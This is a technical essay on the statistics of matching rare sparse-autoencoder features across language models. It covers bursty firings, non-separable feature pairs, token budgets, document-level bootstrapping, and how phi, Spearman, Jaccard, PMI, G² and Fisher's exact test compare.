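Taking only a few tokens from each passage can limit bursts. Bricken and colleagues used 100 million tokens for their feature visualisations but took only ten from each passage, so each passage could contribute at most ten firings of a feature, however long the burst in the original text.

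### Non-separable pairs

A sample correlation near 1 can also mislead when two features are related. Suppose one model has a feature for Lao script, and the other has a feature for several Southeast Asian scripts, including Lao, Thai, Khmer and Burmese. The broader feature fires wherever the Lao feature does, and five times as often overall. If both fire with constant strength, their population correlation is about √(1/5), or 0.45. But if the only document in the sample that uses any of these scripts is in Lao, both features fire on the same tokens and their sample correlation can be 1.

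This is a non-separable pair, meaning that the features are different but the sample contains no text on which they differ. Unlike features that match by chance, these are really related. Anyone who reads the shared examples will find that both features make sense and respond to Lao, but may wrongly conclude that they are the same feature.

How often this happens depends on how much relevant text the sample contains. Suppose the documents are equally long and enter the sample independently. If a sample contains on average one Lao document and four in the other scripts, the other scripts will be missing 1.8% of the time. In a sample a quarter as large, they will be missing 37% of the time. More tokens help only if their source includes the missing text, so the two features can't be distinguished using any amount of text from a collection that excludes Thai, Khmer and Burmese.

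Reshuffling tests do not detect the problem, even when they account for bursts. A test that moves individual tokens breaks up the Lao document and makes the match look far more significant than it is. A test that moves whole documents gives the correct probability of 1 in 1,000 for one Lao document among 1,000. With ten Lao documents and still none in the other scripts, that probability falls below 1 in 10²³. The test correctly detects an association between the Lao feature and the broader feature, because it compares the observed correlation with what independent features would produce. But more Lao documents make the result more significant without providing any evidence that the features are identical.

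The same limit applies to circular shifts, which slide one feature's whole list of activations along the other's and so keep most bursts intact. Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026) used such a test in *The Platonic brain bridge hypothesis* on matched SAE features that help predict human brain activity. They compared the features' correlations with the best result from any shift and reported a probability of 1 in 12,045. This is good evidence that the matched features are related, but a broad feature and a narrow one could also pass this test.

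Bricken and colleagues describe a real case that resembles the Lao example. The neuron most correlated with their Arabic-script feature responds to a mixture of non-English languages, and Arabic made up only a small part of the text that activated it. In their sample of about 40 million tokens, the neuron barely resembled the feature. In a small sample where Arabic was the only foreign language, it could have looked much more like the feature.

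Non-separable pairs are probably common because of feature splitting, which is Bricken and colleagues' term for broad features dividing into narrower ones as a dictionary is enlarged. Their smallest dictionary, with 512 features, has a feature for "the" in mathematical writing. A dictionary with 16,384 features has separate ones for "the" in machine learning, in abstract algebra and in other fields. If the only mathematical document in a sample is a machine-learning paper, the broad feature and the machine-learning feature may fire on the same tokens. Two models whose SAEs divide the same material differently will have many such pairs, and separating narrower features takes more text.

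To rule out a particular non-separable pair, a researcher has to run both models on text where the two features might differ. For the Lao feature, that means adding Thai, Khmer and Burmese text. Choosing this text requires some idea of what each feature responds to, which is hardest to work out when a feature has fired only a few times.

### Tokens that set off many rare features

Rare features can also coincide because they respond to the same odd inputs. In 2023, Neel Nanda replicated Bricken and colleagues' work using a different one-layer model, and they published a summary with their paper. More than half of his SAE's features had firing rates below 1 in 10,000. Almost all of these rare features had nearly the same encoder direction, and 95% of them fired at once on one input.

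The encoder direction, which is the direction of the weights wᵢ in fᵢ(h) = max(0, wᵢ · h + cᵢ), determines when a feature fires. If every feature in the cluster has the same direction w, then wᵢ = sᵢw for some positive number sᵢ, and feature i fires whenever

w · h > −cᵢ/sᵢ.

All the features then depend on the same quantity, w · h, and differ only in how high it must be before they fire. If we rank the tokens by this quantity, a feature with a firing count of 3 fires on the top three, and a feature with a count of 4 fires on those three and the next one. The overlap is always as large as the counts allow, so the phi coefficient reaches its ceiling of √(a/b). This ceiling is 0.87 for counts of 3 and 4, and 1 for any two features with equal counts. The directions of Nanda's features differed slightly, so their real overlaps would be somewhat less regular.

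A single shared token can make millions of feature pairs fire together. Suppose two dictionaries have 4,096 features each, half of each dictionary belongs to a cluster of rare features, and 95% of each cluster fires on the same token. About 1,946 features from each dictionary then fire together, so roughly 3.8 million pairs share at least one firing. If each feature in the clusters instead fired once, on a random token in a sample of a million, only about four pairs would coincide. Any two features that fire only on the shared token have a correlation of 1. A feature may therefore have hundreds of equally good best matches, and the choice among them is arbitrary.

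Nanda found that the features in the cluster had different decoder directions, the dᵢ from which the SAE rebuilds the model's activations. Two of these features can therefore fire on the same tokens while representing different parts of the model's activations. Correlating their activations does not detect this difference, so the features can match without being the same.

It is less clear whether such clusters would match across separately trained language models. The clusters would have to respond to some of the same tokens, and Nanda did not test that. He did find the same encoder direction when he trained another SAE with a different random seed, so a comparison of two SAEs on one model could contain many of these matches. Wang and colleagues used that kind of comparison as a baseline. If their SAEs had such clusters, the baseline could be too high and the difference between models could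 look larger than it is.

Bricken and colleagues suspected that their own cluster of uninterpretable features was a training artefact, and found that longer training eliminated more of them. Nanda found that the shared direction recurred across seeds, and took this as a sign that it reflected something real in the model. Both may be right, since the model may have an unusual direction and training may leave many otherwise unused features pointing along it. Nanda could not interpret the direction. When he forced a new SAE to avoid it, another cluster formed around a different direction.

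Newer training methods seem to have made a separate cluster of very rare features less common. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) studied SAEs that keep only a fixed number of activations per token. On a sample of 15 million tokens, the logarithms of the firing rates formed roughly a single bell curve, without the separate peak that Bricken and colleagues had seen. Training also included a step to revive "dead" features, defined as those that had not fired for 10 million tokens, which discourages rates below about 1 in 10 million. But a feature with that rate fires only 1.5 times on average in 15 million tokens, so the sample provides little information about the rarest features.

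Other evidence suggests that the problem partly remains. *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) examined open-source SAEs from the same research and found that their features' firing rates mostly followed a Zipf distribution, in which frequency falls steadily with rank, but that the rarest features departed considerably from this pattern. The paper attributes this to rarely firing features receiving few training updates, which makes them less useful, so they fire even less.

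The outcome also depends on the model. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applied the same SAE design and settings to GPT-2 and to AlphaFold3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules. Almost no features were dead in GPT-2, but 72% were in AlphaFold3. The paper attributes the difference to a few dimensions with extreme activations, which give the average activation a dominant direction. Features that point against this direction are dead from the start. Dead features cannot produce matches, but the result shows that one direction in a model can affect a large part of a dictionary.

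None of these later studies tests whether rare features still share an encoder direction or fire together on particular tokens. The distribution of firing rates can't show this, because a hundred features that each fire once give the same distribution whether they all fire on the same token or each fire on a different one. Researchers would need to count how many rare features fire on each token. If a few tokens account for most of the shared firings among highly correlated rare pairs, counting those pairs greatly overstates how much independent evidence they provide.

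## How many tokens does a trustworthy estimate need?

A sample is large enough to estimate the correlation between two features when the rarer one fires often enough, and in enough separate documents. If a feature fires on 1 token in 100,000, the other 99,999 tokens add almost no information about its correlation with a similarly rare feature. A researcher can therefore work out how many firings an estimate needs and then convert that number into tokens.

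Ruling out coincidence takes fewer tokens than measuring a correlation precisely. Ten firings per feature, each in a different unrelated document, are enough to rule out most coincidences, because random placement almost never gives two such features a correlation above 0.2. Finding out whether the true correlation is closer to 0.5 or 0.9 takes many more firings.

### The standard error in terms of firings

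Suppose that two features fire n times each, and that each firing of the first has a probability t of falling on a token where the second also fires. Call t the true overlap share. The phi coefficient is then about K/n, where K is the overlap count, and K behaves like the number of heads in n tosses of a biased coin. Its standard error is about

√[t(1 − t)/n].

The formula does not include the number of tokens N. The table below applies the formula to three samples that all have a phi coefficient of 0.7. The last column gives the 95% Wilson interval, which contains every value of t that would put the observed share within 1.96 standard errors of t.

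| Shared firings | Standard error | 95% interval for the overlap share |
|---|---|---|
| 7 of 10 | 0.145 | 0.40 to 0.89 |
| 70 of 100 | 0.046 | 0.60 to 0.78 |
| 700 of 1,000 | 0.014 | 0.67 to 0.73 |

With ten firings, the data fit a weak match about as well as a strong one.

The Wilson interval is most useful when every firing matches, because the standard error formula then gives zero, as if the estimate were exact. For n matches out of n, the lower end of the Wilson interval is n/(n + 3.84), which is 0.44 for three firings and 0.72 for ten. A pair needs 73 firings, all shared, before the lower end reaches 0.95, the threshold Wang and colleagues use to count very close matches.

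The formula slightly overstates the standard error because it treats both firing counts as fixed, although in a real sample they vary together with the overlap. Allowing for this multiplies the variance by 1 − t/2, which makes the standard error about 19% smaller at t = 0.7. The activation correlation can be less precise than the phi coefficient because a few strong firings may dominate it. If the two activations are equal wherever both features fire, the same formula holds approximately for the activation correlation, with n replaced by the effective number of firings.

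None of these intervals accounts for the search for a best match. Suppose a feature with ten firings has ten candidates in the other model, each with a true overlap share of 0.5. If their errors are independent, the highest sample overlap among them will average 0.74. With 1,000 firings, the average falls to 0.52. Feature splitting could easily produce several similarly good candidates, though their errors would be partly correlated, which would make the overestimate smaller. One remedy is to choose the match on half of the documents and estimate its correlation on the other half, but this leaves only half the firings for the estimate.

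A study can report a precise mean correlation over a whole dictionary even if most of its individual matches are uncertain. If the correlation for each of Pythia's 294,912 features had a standard error of 0.145 and the errors were independent, the mean would have a standard error of 0.0003. The true figure would be larger because many features fire in the same documents, so their errors are not independent. Averaging does not remove the overestimate from choosing the best candidate, because that overestimate raises every feature's correlation.

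### From firings to tokens

To estimate an overlap share of t to within a margin d with 95% confidence, a researcher needs about

n = 1.96² · t(1 − t)/d²

firings, and so N = n/p tokens, where p is the firing rate. At t = 0.7, a margin of 0.05 takes 323 firings. The table is a calculation from these two formulas, not a result from any study, and it assumes independent firings.

| Firing rate | Margin 0.10 (81 firings) | Margin 0.05 (323 firings) | Margin 0.02 (2,017 firings) |
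|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 81,000 tokens | 323,000 | 2 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 810,000 | 3.2 million | 20 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 8.1 million | 32 million | 202 million |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 81 million | 323 million | 2 billion |

The number of tokens needed changes only moderately with the overlap share t. A margin of 0.05 takes 385 firings at t = 0.5 and 139 at t = 0.9. The firing rate matters far more, since a feature that is ten times rarer needs ten times as many tokens. If the two features fire at different rates, the rarer one largely determines how many tokens are needed.

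Rare features need more tokens than frequent ones, so a researcher can estimate correlations for the frequent features from the first few million tokens and process more text only for the rare ones. Storage is a minor problem because the researcher only needs to save the positions and strengths of each rare feature's few hundred firings. Most of the compute goes into running both language models and their SAEs over the text.

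*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) points out that an SAE that keeps a fixed number k of activations per token can produce at most Nk firings from N tokens. A dictionary of m features can therefore average at most Nk/m firings per feature. In the wider dictionaries of He and colleagues, features fire on average about once every 2,600 tokens, so a million tokens would provide about 385 firings per feature on average. That is just above the 323 in the table, and the typical feature would have fewer.

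Counting firings also requires a fixed rule for what counts as one. Some SAEs keep only the largest activations across a whole batch of tokens, so a feature may fire on a token in one batch but not on the same token in another. *MetaSAEs* (2026), which measures how often features of the same SAE fire together, therefore gives each feature its own threshold. It used 5 million tokens to choose thresholds that reproduced each feature's original firing rate as closely as possible, then measured firing rates over another 35 million. This makes firings reproducible, but it is less reliable for the rarest features, because a feature that fires on 1 in a million tokens would have only about five firings from which to set its threshold.

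### Features that never fire in the sample

A feature with firing rate p has probability (1 − p)^N of never firing in a sample of N tokens, or about e^(−Np) when p is small. If a feature fires on 1 in 100,000 tokens, there is a 37% chance that it never fires in a sample of 100,000 tokens.

Seeing no firings in N tokens therefore puts only an upper limit on a feature's firing rate p. The largest rate that would produce no firings 5% of the time solves e^(−Np) = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/N. Zero firings in 100,000 tokens are compatible with any rate up to about 1 in 33,000, and a feature at that limit would fire about 30 times in a million tokens. The features that He and colleagues call inactive, which do not fire in 100,000 tokens, could include many that a longer sample would make usable. By the same formula, a researcher needs about 3/p tokens for a 95% chance of seeing a feature at least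 once.

Features that appear in a short sample look more frequent than they are. Suppose many features each fire on 1 in 100,000 tokens, and a researcher runs 100,000 tokens, then drops the features that never fired. The remaining features fire 1.58 times on average, so their estimated rates are 58% too high. A token budget based on these estimates would be too small.

Seeing no firings is even weaker evidence when a feature's firings cluster in a few documents. For example, a feature might fire on every token of 1 document in 1,000 and nowhere else. If every document has 1,000 tokens, the feature's firing rate is 1 in 1,000, and a sample of a million tokens should contain 1,000 firings on average. But that sample has only 1,000 documents, so there is again a 37% chance that it contains no firings. N in the upper limit of 3/N must therefore be the number of documents. If the feature fires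 in none of 1,000 sampled documents, it may still fire in as many as 3 in 1,000 documents in the text as a whole.

Even deliberate tests can miss a feature. In *From Input to Output* (2026), researchers ran candidate tokens from a model's vocabulary through short, controlled contexts. One feature did not activate on any token in the first scan, but it did when the researchers added a context containing the word "Despite". Testing the full vocabulary in one context can therefore miss inputs that activate a feature.

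### Correcting for clustered firings

The token budget above assumes that every firing is a new piece of evidence. Since firings come in bursts, the actual requirement is higher. Survey statisticians face the same problem when they interview several members of each household, and they correct for it with the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Here m is the number of firings per document, counting only documents where the feature fires, and ρ is the correlation between whether one firing has a match and whether another firing in the same document does. Dividing the firing count by the design effect gives the number of independent firings that would be equally informative.

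Clustering doesn't reduce precision when ρ is 0, but when ρ is 1, either all the firings in a document match or none do, so each document counts as one firing. For a feature with ten firings per document and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 5.5. A margin of 0.05 then requires about 1,780 firings instead of 323. If the feature fires on 1 in 100,000 tokens, this raises the budget from 32 million tokens to 178 million.

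When documents differ in their number of firings, using the simple average overstates the number of independent firings. A better choice is Σ mᵢ²/Σ mᵢ, which weights each document's count mᵢ by itself. Suppose a feature fires once in each of nine documents and 91 times in a tenth. The simple average is 10, but the weighted average is 82.9. With ρ = 0.5, the 100 firings are equivalent to about 2.4 independent ones using the weighted average, compared with 18 using the simple average.

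A researcher cannot estimate ρ reliably for a single rare pair, because that would take several documents with several firings each. Pooling many pairs with similar firing rates gives a usable value, but ρ for some pairs will differ from it.

Spreading the sample over more documents reduces m. When training their SAEs, He and colleagues cut each document to 1,024 tokens and shuffled the activations from different documents, because activations within one document are highly correlated. Cutting the documents would help with estimating a correlation, but shuffling would not, because it reorders the tokens without adding documents. Taking only a few tokens per document, as Bricken and colleagues did for their visualisations, is more effective but takes more computation, since a model has to process the preceding text to compute the activations at any chosen token.

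### A bootstrap over documents

A bootstrap estimates how much a result would vary between samples by repeatedly resampling the data at hand. To preserve bursts, it should resample whole documents:

1. Divide the sample into documents, and treat copies or near-copies of the same page as one document.
2. For each document and each pair of features, record the number of tokens and the five sums Σx, Σy, Σx², Σy² and Σxy.
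3. Draw as many documents as the sample contains, at random and with replacement. Some documents will appear several times, and about 37% will not appear at all.
4. Add up the recorded numbers for the drawn documents, counting repeated documents each time, and compute the correlation.
5. Repeat the third and fourth steps a few thousand times. The range that contains the middle 95% of the correlations is an approximate 95% interval.

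Resampling whole documents requires no estimate of ρ, because the resampled documents keep their clustering. Suppose a feature fires ten times in each of ten documents, and all of its firings are matched in seven documents and none in the other three. Resampling single tokens would give an interval close to the one for 70 matches in 100, while resampling documents would give a much wider interval, closer to the one for 7 in 10.

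The bootstrap fails when a feature fires in only one or two documents. If both features fire in just one document, and fire identically there, the correlation is 1 in every resample that includes the document and undefined in the 37% that leave it out. The interval runs from 1 to 1, which looks precise even though the evidence is a single event that could be a coincidence. The interval is the same if the features fire in two documents and match fully in both.

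Small samples often show a perfect match between features that are only mediocre matches. If the features match in 70% of all documents where the first one fires, a sample with two such documents will show a perfect match 49% of the time, one with five will do so 17% of the time, and one with ten about 3%. The Wilson interval reflects this uncertainty better than the bootstrap does if each document is counted as a single firing. For two matches out of two, its lower end is 0.34. A study that uses the bootstrap should therefore also report the number of documents behind each correlation and avoid bootstrap intervals for features that occur in only a few documents.

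The bootstrap can only reweight documents already in the sample, so more resamples don't help, and the bootstrap cannot reveal a non-separable pair.

A bootstrap interval for a mean correlation describes the uncertainty of the mean, not of each pair's correlation. *Linguistic Universals* (Zhou and Salhan, 2025) proposes a way to match SAE features between models trained on different languages. Each model would be run on translations of the same sentences, and the features would be correlated over sentences and paired one to one. Bootstrapping the sentences would then give a 95% interval for the alignment score, which is the mean correlation of the matched pairs. That interval could be narrow even if a feature that responds to only one sentence had been paired with an unrelated feature that responds to the same one.

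### The samples that studies have used

Most published samples are too small to measure correlations for the rarest features. The table below lists several of these samples and the firing rates at which a feature would be expected to fire 10 and 323 times in each. The rates are those counts divided by the number of tokens in the sample, not figures from the studies. They ignore clustering, so the true limits are higher.

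In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) correlated individual neurons across five GPT-2 models trained from different seeds. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed such neurons through training. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained one dictionary for four language models and compared it with separately trained SAEs whose features they matched by correlation. EleutherAI, an open-source AI research group, compared SAEs trained with different seeds on one layer of Pythia-160M. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also compared SAEs across seeds.

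| Study | Purpose of the sample | Sample size | Rate for 10 firings | Rate for 323 firings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gurnee and colleagues | Correlating neurons | 100 million tokens | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 310,000 |
| Bricken and colleagues | Matching the Arabic feature | 41 million tokens | 1 in 4.1 million | 1 in 127,000 |
| *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* | Correlating neurons | 5 million tokens | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 15,500 |
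| Wang and colleagues | Correlating SAE features | 1 million tokens | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 3,100 |
| Ognev and colleagues | Correlating SAE features | 300,000 positions | 1 in 30,000 | 1 in 930 |
| Zhou and Salhan | Correlating SAE features (planned) | N sentences, number left open | 10 in N sentences | 323 in N sentences |
| EleutherAI | Counting firings only | 10 million tokens | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 31,000 |
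| *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* | Counting firings only | 106,496 activations | 1 in 10,600 | 1 in 330 |

The million tokens that Wang and colleagues used are enough for a margin of 0.05 only for features near the frequent end of the typical range. A feature that fires on 1 in 100,000 tokens would fire about 10 times in that sample, so its interval would be about as wide as the one for 7 matches in 10.

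The largest sample was used for neurons, although most neurons have the least need for a large sample. Gurnee and colleagues found that neurons without a close counterpart in other models usually have roughly bell-shaped inputs to their activation function, with little skew. Ordinary large-sample theory works well for such data. Neurons that recur across models are more like SAE features, because they are active less often and their inputs have very high skew and kurtosis.

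The sample of 300,000 positions that Ognev and colleagues used is better than its size suggests. Each position is a stretch of text that all four models' tokenizers can reproduce exactly, and 128 of the 32,768 features fire at each one, so a feature fires about 1,170 times on average. Ognev and colleagues also required both features of a matched pair to fire at least ten times. That rules out matches based on a single firing, but a pair at the minimum would still have a very wide interval.

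The limit is stricter for samples of sentences, because each sentence counts as one observation however many tokens it contains. With 1,000 sentences, a margin of 0.05 would be possible only for features that respond to about a third of them. Zhou and Salhan expect to find shared features for punctuation, numerals and structural delimiters. These may well be frequent enough, but most features for particular topics would not be.

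The last two studies in the table avoid estimating rare correlations by matching features through their weights. EleutherAI compared both encoder and decoder directions, while *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* uses decoder directions. Weights can be compared this way when both SAEs belong to the same language model, because they then share a basis. The token sample in these studies affects only the estimated firing rates, which are easier to measure. A count of n independent firings has a relative standard error of about 1/√n, or 32% for ten firings and 10% for 100. Small mistakes in calculating the rates matter little by comparison. For example, the original code behind the default SAEs in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* counted firings over 106,496 activations but divided by 100,000, which made every rate 6.5% too high.

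### Collecting text that triggers a rare feature

Observing one rare feature in random text can take hundreds of millions of tokens. Targeted sampling, in which the researcher looks for text likely to activate the feature, takes less compute. For a feature that seems to respond to Lao script, the researcher can add Lao documents. If a feature's meaning is unclear, the researcher can search a large collection for passages similar to those known to activate it, or try candidate tokens directly, as in *From Input to Output*.

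Direct tests can also correct a mistaken idea of what a feature does. One feature in *From Input to Output* had 45 examples on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing SAE features, and most of them showed it firing on the English word "the". A scan of the full vocabulary found 22 other tokens that activated it but didn't appear in those examples. These tokens, together with related words in Italian, French, Arabic, Thai and Hebrew, suggested that the feature responds to expressions of location in many languages, so a researcher who relied on the 45 examples would have collected the wrong text.

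Targeted text biases the estimate, however. Suppose that two features each fire on 1,000 of 100 million tokens and share 500 of those tokens, so that their phi coefficient is 0.5. A researcher collects all 1,000 tokens on which the first feature fires and adds a million random tokens from the rest. This sample includes all 500 shared tokens, but only about five of the 500 tokens on which the second feature fires alone. The counts are then a = 1,000, b = 505 and K = 500, and the phi coefficient is 500/√(1,000 × 505), or about 0.70. The estimate is too high because the sample leaves out most of the tokens on which the second feature fires without the first.

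Weighting each token by the inverse of its probability of entering the sample removes this bias. The approximate formula for sparse features becomes

r ≈ Σ wₜxₜyₜ / √(Σ wₜxₜ² · Σ wₜyₜ²),

where wₜ is the weight of token t. In the example, the targeted tokens have a weight of 1 and the random ones a weight of about 100. The five unmatched firings then stand for 500, b becomes 1,000, and the phi coefficient returns to 0.5.

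Weighting does not restore the precision of a full sample. The random tokens will usually contain between one and ten unmatched firings, so the weighted phi coefficient will usually lie between 0.65 and 0.41. Although the sample contains 1,000 firings of the first feature, the estimate's precision depends mostly on about five firings of the second.

Selecting text for both features solves this. If the researcher keeps every token on which either feature fires, or a uniformly random fraction of those tokens, shared and unshared firings enter the sample at the same rate and no weights are needed. The researcher can also leave out nearly all tokens on which neither feature fires. However, this method requires running both models over the larger collection at least once to find the firings.

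If the researcher writes the text or finds it through a web search, the probability of selection is unknown and no correct weights exist. The correlation then describes only the chosen text. Such text can still separate a non-separable pair, because doing so doesn't require estimating how common the text is.

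## Do rank correlations or co-activation measures do better than Pearson?

Rank correlations and co-activation measures are less sensitive than the Pearson correlation to a few very strong activations, but most are just as misleading for features that fire only a few times. If two features each fire once, on the same token, their Spearman correlation, Jaccard similarity and several other common measures of overlap all equal 1. Statistical tests of association account for the number of firings, but they measure how strong the evidence for an association is, not how closely the two features agree.

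### How one strong activation can dominate

Suppose two features each fire on 20 tokens in a million and share only one of them. Each has an activation of 50 on the shared token and 1 on the other 19 tokens where it fires. The sum of products is 2,500 and each sum of squares is 2,519, so the Pearson correlation of their activations is about 0.99. The phi coefficient, which depends only on whether each feature fires, is 1/20, or 0.05.

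The two results differ so much because the Pearson formula squares the activations. The shared token is one of 20 firings but accounts for 99.2% of each feature's sum of squares. The effective number of firings, (Σ xₜ²)² / Σ xₜ⁴, is only 1.02, so the correlation depends almost entirely on one token.

Much smaller differences in strength also matter. In the table below, only the activation on the shared token varies, and each feature's other 19 firings stay at 1.

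| Activation on the shared token | Activation correlation | Effective number of firings | Phi coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 20 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 15.1 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.57 | 3.0 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.84 | 1.4 | 0.05 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 1.02 | 0.05 |

Giving strong activations more weight makes sense because they can be more reliable. Bricken and colleagues' Arabic feature, for example, indicated Arabic script more reliably when its activation was high. The phi coefficient counts weak firings as heavily as strong ones, so it can understate how well two features with the same meaning agree.

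One compromise is to compress the activations before computing the Pearson correlation. Replacing each activation x with ln(1 + x) lowers the correlation in the last row from 0.99 to 0.63. Another compromise is to report the activation correlation and the phi coefficient together. A high correlation with a low phi coefficient suggests a few strong tokens dominate. The opposite pattern suggests the features fire on the same tokens but with different strengths.

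### Why Spearman's correlation is almost the phi coefficient

Spearman's rank correlation replaces each value with its rank and applies the Pearson formula to the ranks. Tied values receive the average of the ranks they occupy. Spearman's correlation is often used for data with extreme values, because the largest value ranks only one place above the next largest, however far apart they are.

In ordinary data, ranks preserve most of the information about which values are larger, but for a sparse feature they record little more than whether it fired, because almost every token ties at zero. If a feature fires on 20 tokens in a million, the other 999,980 tokens each have a rank of 499,990.5, and the 20 firings take ranks 999,981 to 1,000,000. The average firing therefore ranks 500,000 places above a token where the feature doesn't fire, while the strongest firing ranks at most 19 places above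 the weakest.

The same is true for other firing counts. If a feature fires *a* times, its silent tokens all have rank (N − a + 1)/2, and its firings have average rank N − (a − 1)/2. The difference is always N/2, whereas the firings span only a − 1 ranks. Spearman's correlation is therefore very close to the phi coefficient for any rare feature. In the example with activations of 50 and 1, Spearman's correlation is 0.049983 and phi is 0.049981.

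Even when a feature fires on 10% of tokens, the ranks of its firings differ only modestly, lying between 0.45N and 0.55N above the rank of the silent tokens. Kendall's tau, another rank correlation, is also close to the phi coefficient when corrected for ties. It compares tokens in pairs, and for a rare feature, nearly every pair with different activations consists of one firing and one silent token.

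Spearman's correlation keeps a few strong activations from dominating the estimate, but it doesn't solve the problem of small counts. If two unrelated features each fire once, on the same token, their ranks are identical and their correlation is 1. A search among many candidates would find practically as many of these false matches with Spearman's correlation as with the phi coefficient.

### What happens when the zeros are left out

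Computing Spearman's correlation over only the K tokens on which both features fire restores the information about activation strength, but the result no longer depends on how often the features fire together. Suppose two features fire 1,000 times each, fire together on ten tokens, and have activations in the same rank order on those ten. Their correlation over the shared tokens is 1, although each feature fires without the other on 99% of its tokens and their phi coefficient is 0.01.

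Small counts also cause more trouble here, because the number of shared tokens, K, can't exceed the smaller firing count. The correlation is undefined with one shared token, and with two it can only be 1 or −1 unless there is a tie. If the strengths are unrelated, the probability of a perfect positive correlation is 1 in 2 for two shared tokens, 1 in 6 for three and 1 in 120 for five. The measure is useful as a second figure for pairs with many shared firings, but not for finding matches.

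Restricting the sample to tokens on which at least one feature fires doesn't solve the problem either. If two features fire ten times each and share seven tokens, their phi coefficient is 0.7 over a million tokens but −0.3 over the 13 tokens on which at least one fires. The smaller sample has no tokens on which both are silent, so whenever one feature is silent, the other fires. Each token on which both are silent carries little information, but dropping them all can make a close match look like a negative association.

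### Measures based on overlap

Co-activation measures use the firing counts a and b and the overlap count K, but not the strength of each firing. The simplest are the two conditional firing probabilities: K/a is the share of the first feature's firings on which the second also fires, and K/b is the share of the second's firings on which the first also fires. Several common measures combine these two numbers. *The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) lists formulas for the measures in the table below, apart from the conditional probabilities.

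The last column gives their values for a narrow feature that fires 100 times and a broad one that fires 500 times, including on all 100 of the narrow feature's tokens. The Lao feature and the broader feature for Southeast Asian scripts would overlap in this way in a sample that contained all those scripts.

| Measure | Formula | Narrow feature inside a broad one |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional firing probabilities | K/a and K/b | 1 and 0.2 |
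| Jaccard similarity | K/(a + b − K) | 0.2 |
| Dice score | 2K/(a + b) | 0.33 |
| Phi coefficient for rare features | about K/√(ab) | 0.45 |
| Overlap coefficient | K/min(a, b) | 1 |
| Simple matching coefficient | (N − a − b + 2K)/N | 0.9996 for N = 1 million |

The Dice score is the harmonic mean of the two conditional probabilities, the phi coefficient is approximately their geometric mean, and the overlap coefficient is the larger of the two. The Jaccard similarity equals D/(2 − D), where D is the Dice score, so Jaccard and Dice always rank pairs in the same order. Choosing between them changes only where to set a threshold.

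The overlap coefficient is suitable for finding a narrow feature inside a broad one, but not for deciding whether two features are the same. A difference in breadth lowers Jaccard and Dice more than it lowers the phi coefficient. The simple matching coefficient is useless for rare features because it counts tokens where neither feature fires as agreement. Two features that each fire ten times in a million tokens, but never together, still score 0.99998.

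### Measures that compare the overlap with chance

None of these ratios except the exact phi coefficient and the simple matching coefficient contains N, so they do not show how surprising an overlap is. Pointwise mutual information, or PMI, compares the overlap with the ab/N shared tokens expected from random placement:

PMI = log₂[K / (ab/N)] = log₂[NK/(ab)].

A PMI of 1 bit means that the features fire together twice as often as expected, and each further bit doubles the ratio again.

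The log-likelihood ratio, usually written G², compares all four cells of the table of firings with their expected counts:

G² = 2 Σ O ln(O/E).

Here O is the observed count in a cell, E is the count expected if the features were independent, and an empty cell contributes zero. G² is twice the logarithm of the ratio of the data's probability under the best-fitting model that allows an association to their probability under the best-fitting model without one. For large counts, one can convert G² into an approximate p-value using a chi-squared distribution, the distribution of a squared normal variable.

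Fisher's exact test does not need this approximation. It sums the hypergeometric probabilities of the observed overlap and all larger overlaps to get the probability of at least that much overlap by chance.

The following table applies the measures to three pairs of features in a sample of a million tokens.

| Measure | a = b = K = 1 | a = b = 10, K = 7 | a = b = K = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi coefficient | 1 | 0.70 | 1 |
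| Jaccard similarity | 1 | 0.54 | 1 |
| Dice score, overlap coefficient and conditional firing probability | 1 | 0.70 | 1 |
| PMI | 19.9 bits | 16.1 bits | 10.0 bits |
| G² | 29.6 | 156 | about 15,800 |
| Fisher's exact test | 1 in a million | 7 × 10⁻³⁵ | about 10⁻³⁴³² |

If two features each fire only once, on the same token, the phi coefficient and the similarity ratios give them the same score as two features that match on all of a thousand firings. This single coincidence also scores higher than a pair that matches on seven firings out of ten. PMI is even less suitable for ranking matches, because it is highest for the single coincidence. When two features overlap completely, their PMI is log₂(N/a), where N is the number of tokens and a is the number of times each feature fires, so it rises by one bit each time the firing count halves.

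PMI also fails to distinguish a feature's exact duplicate from a feature that overlaps with it by chance. If a feature fires *a* times in N tokens, its PMI with an exact duplicate is log₂(N/a), and so is its PMI with any feature that fires only once, on one of those *a* tokens.

G² and Fisher's test are the only measures in the table that rank the pairs by strength of evidence, because each additional matched firing makes coincidence less likely.

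### What text statistics adds

Computational linguists have long faced the same problem with rare words. Dunning's *Accurate Methods for the Statistics of Surprise and Coincidence* (1993) introduced the log-likelihood ratio to the field. He objected that researchers often assumed normal distributions without justification. That assumption limited the analysis of rare events, which make up a large fraction of real text. He recommended likelihood-ratio tests because they give good results with relatively small samples.

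For the pair with a single shared token, the standard chi-squared statistic, Nφ², is a million, which gives an approximate probability that is far too small. G² is 29.6, which corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 19 million. That is much closer to the exact value of 1 in a million, but still too small by a factor of 19.

This factor matters in a search. Among 589,824 candidates that each fire once, the expected number of perfect matches by chance is about 0.59 under the exact test, but only 0.03 under the approximation based on G². A researcher using a 5% threshold for the whole search would therefore accept such a match with G² and reject it with the exact test. A search of this size produces at least one perfect match by chance about 45% of the time.

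In *On Log-Likelihood-Ratios and the Significance of Rare Events*, Moore describes G² as widely used but still controversial, and compares it with Fisher's exact test on associations between words in two languages. This is similar to matching features across models, since both involve searching one large vocabulary for partners of the items in another. Feature matching has little need for the G² approximation, because the exact probability is easy to compute from a, b, K and N.

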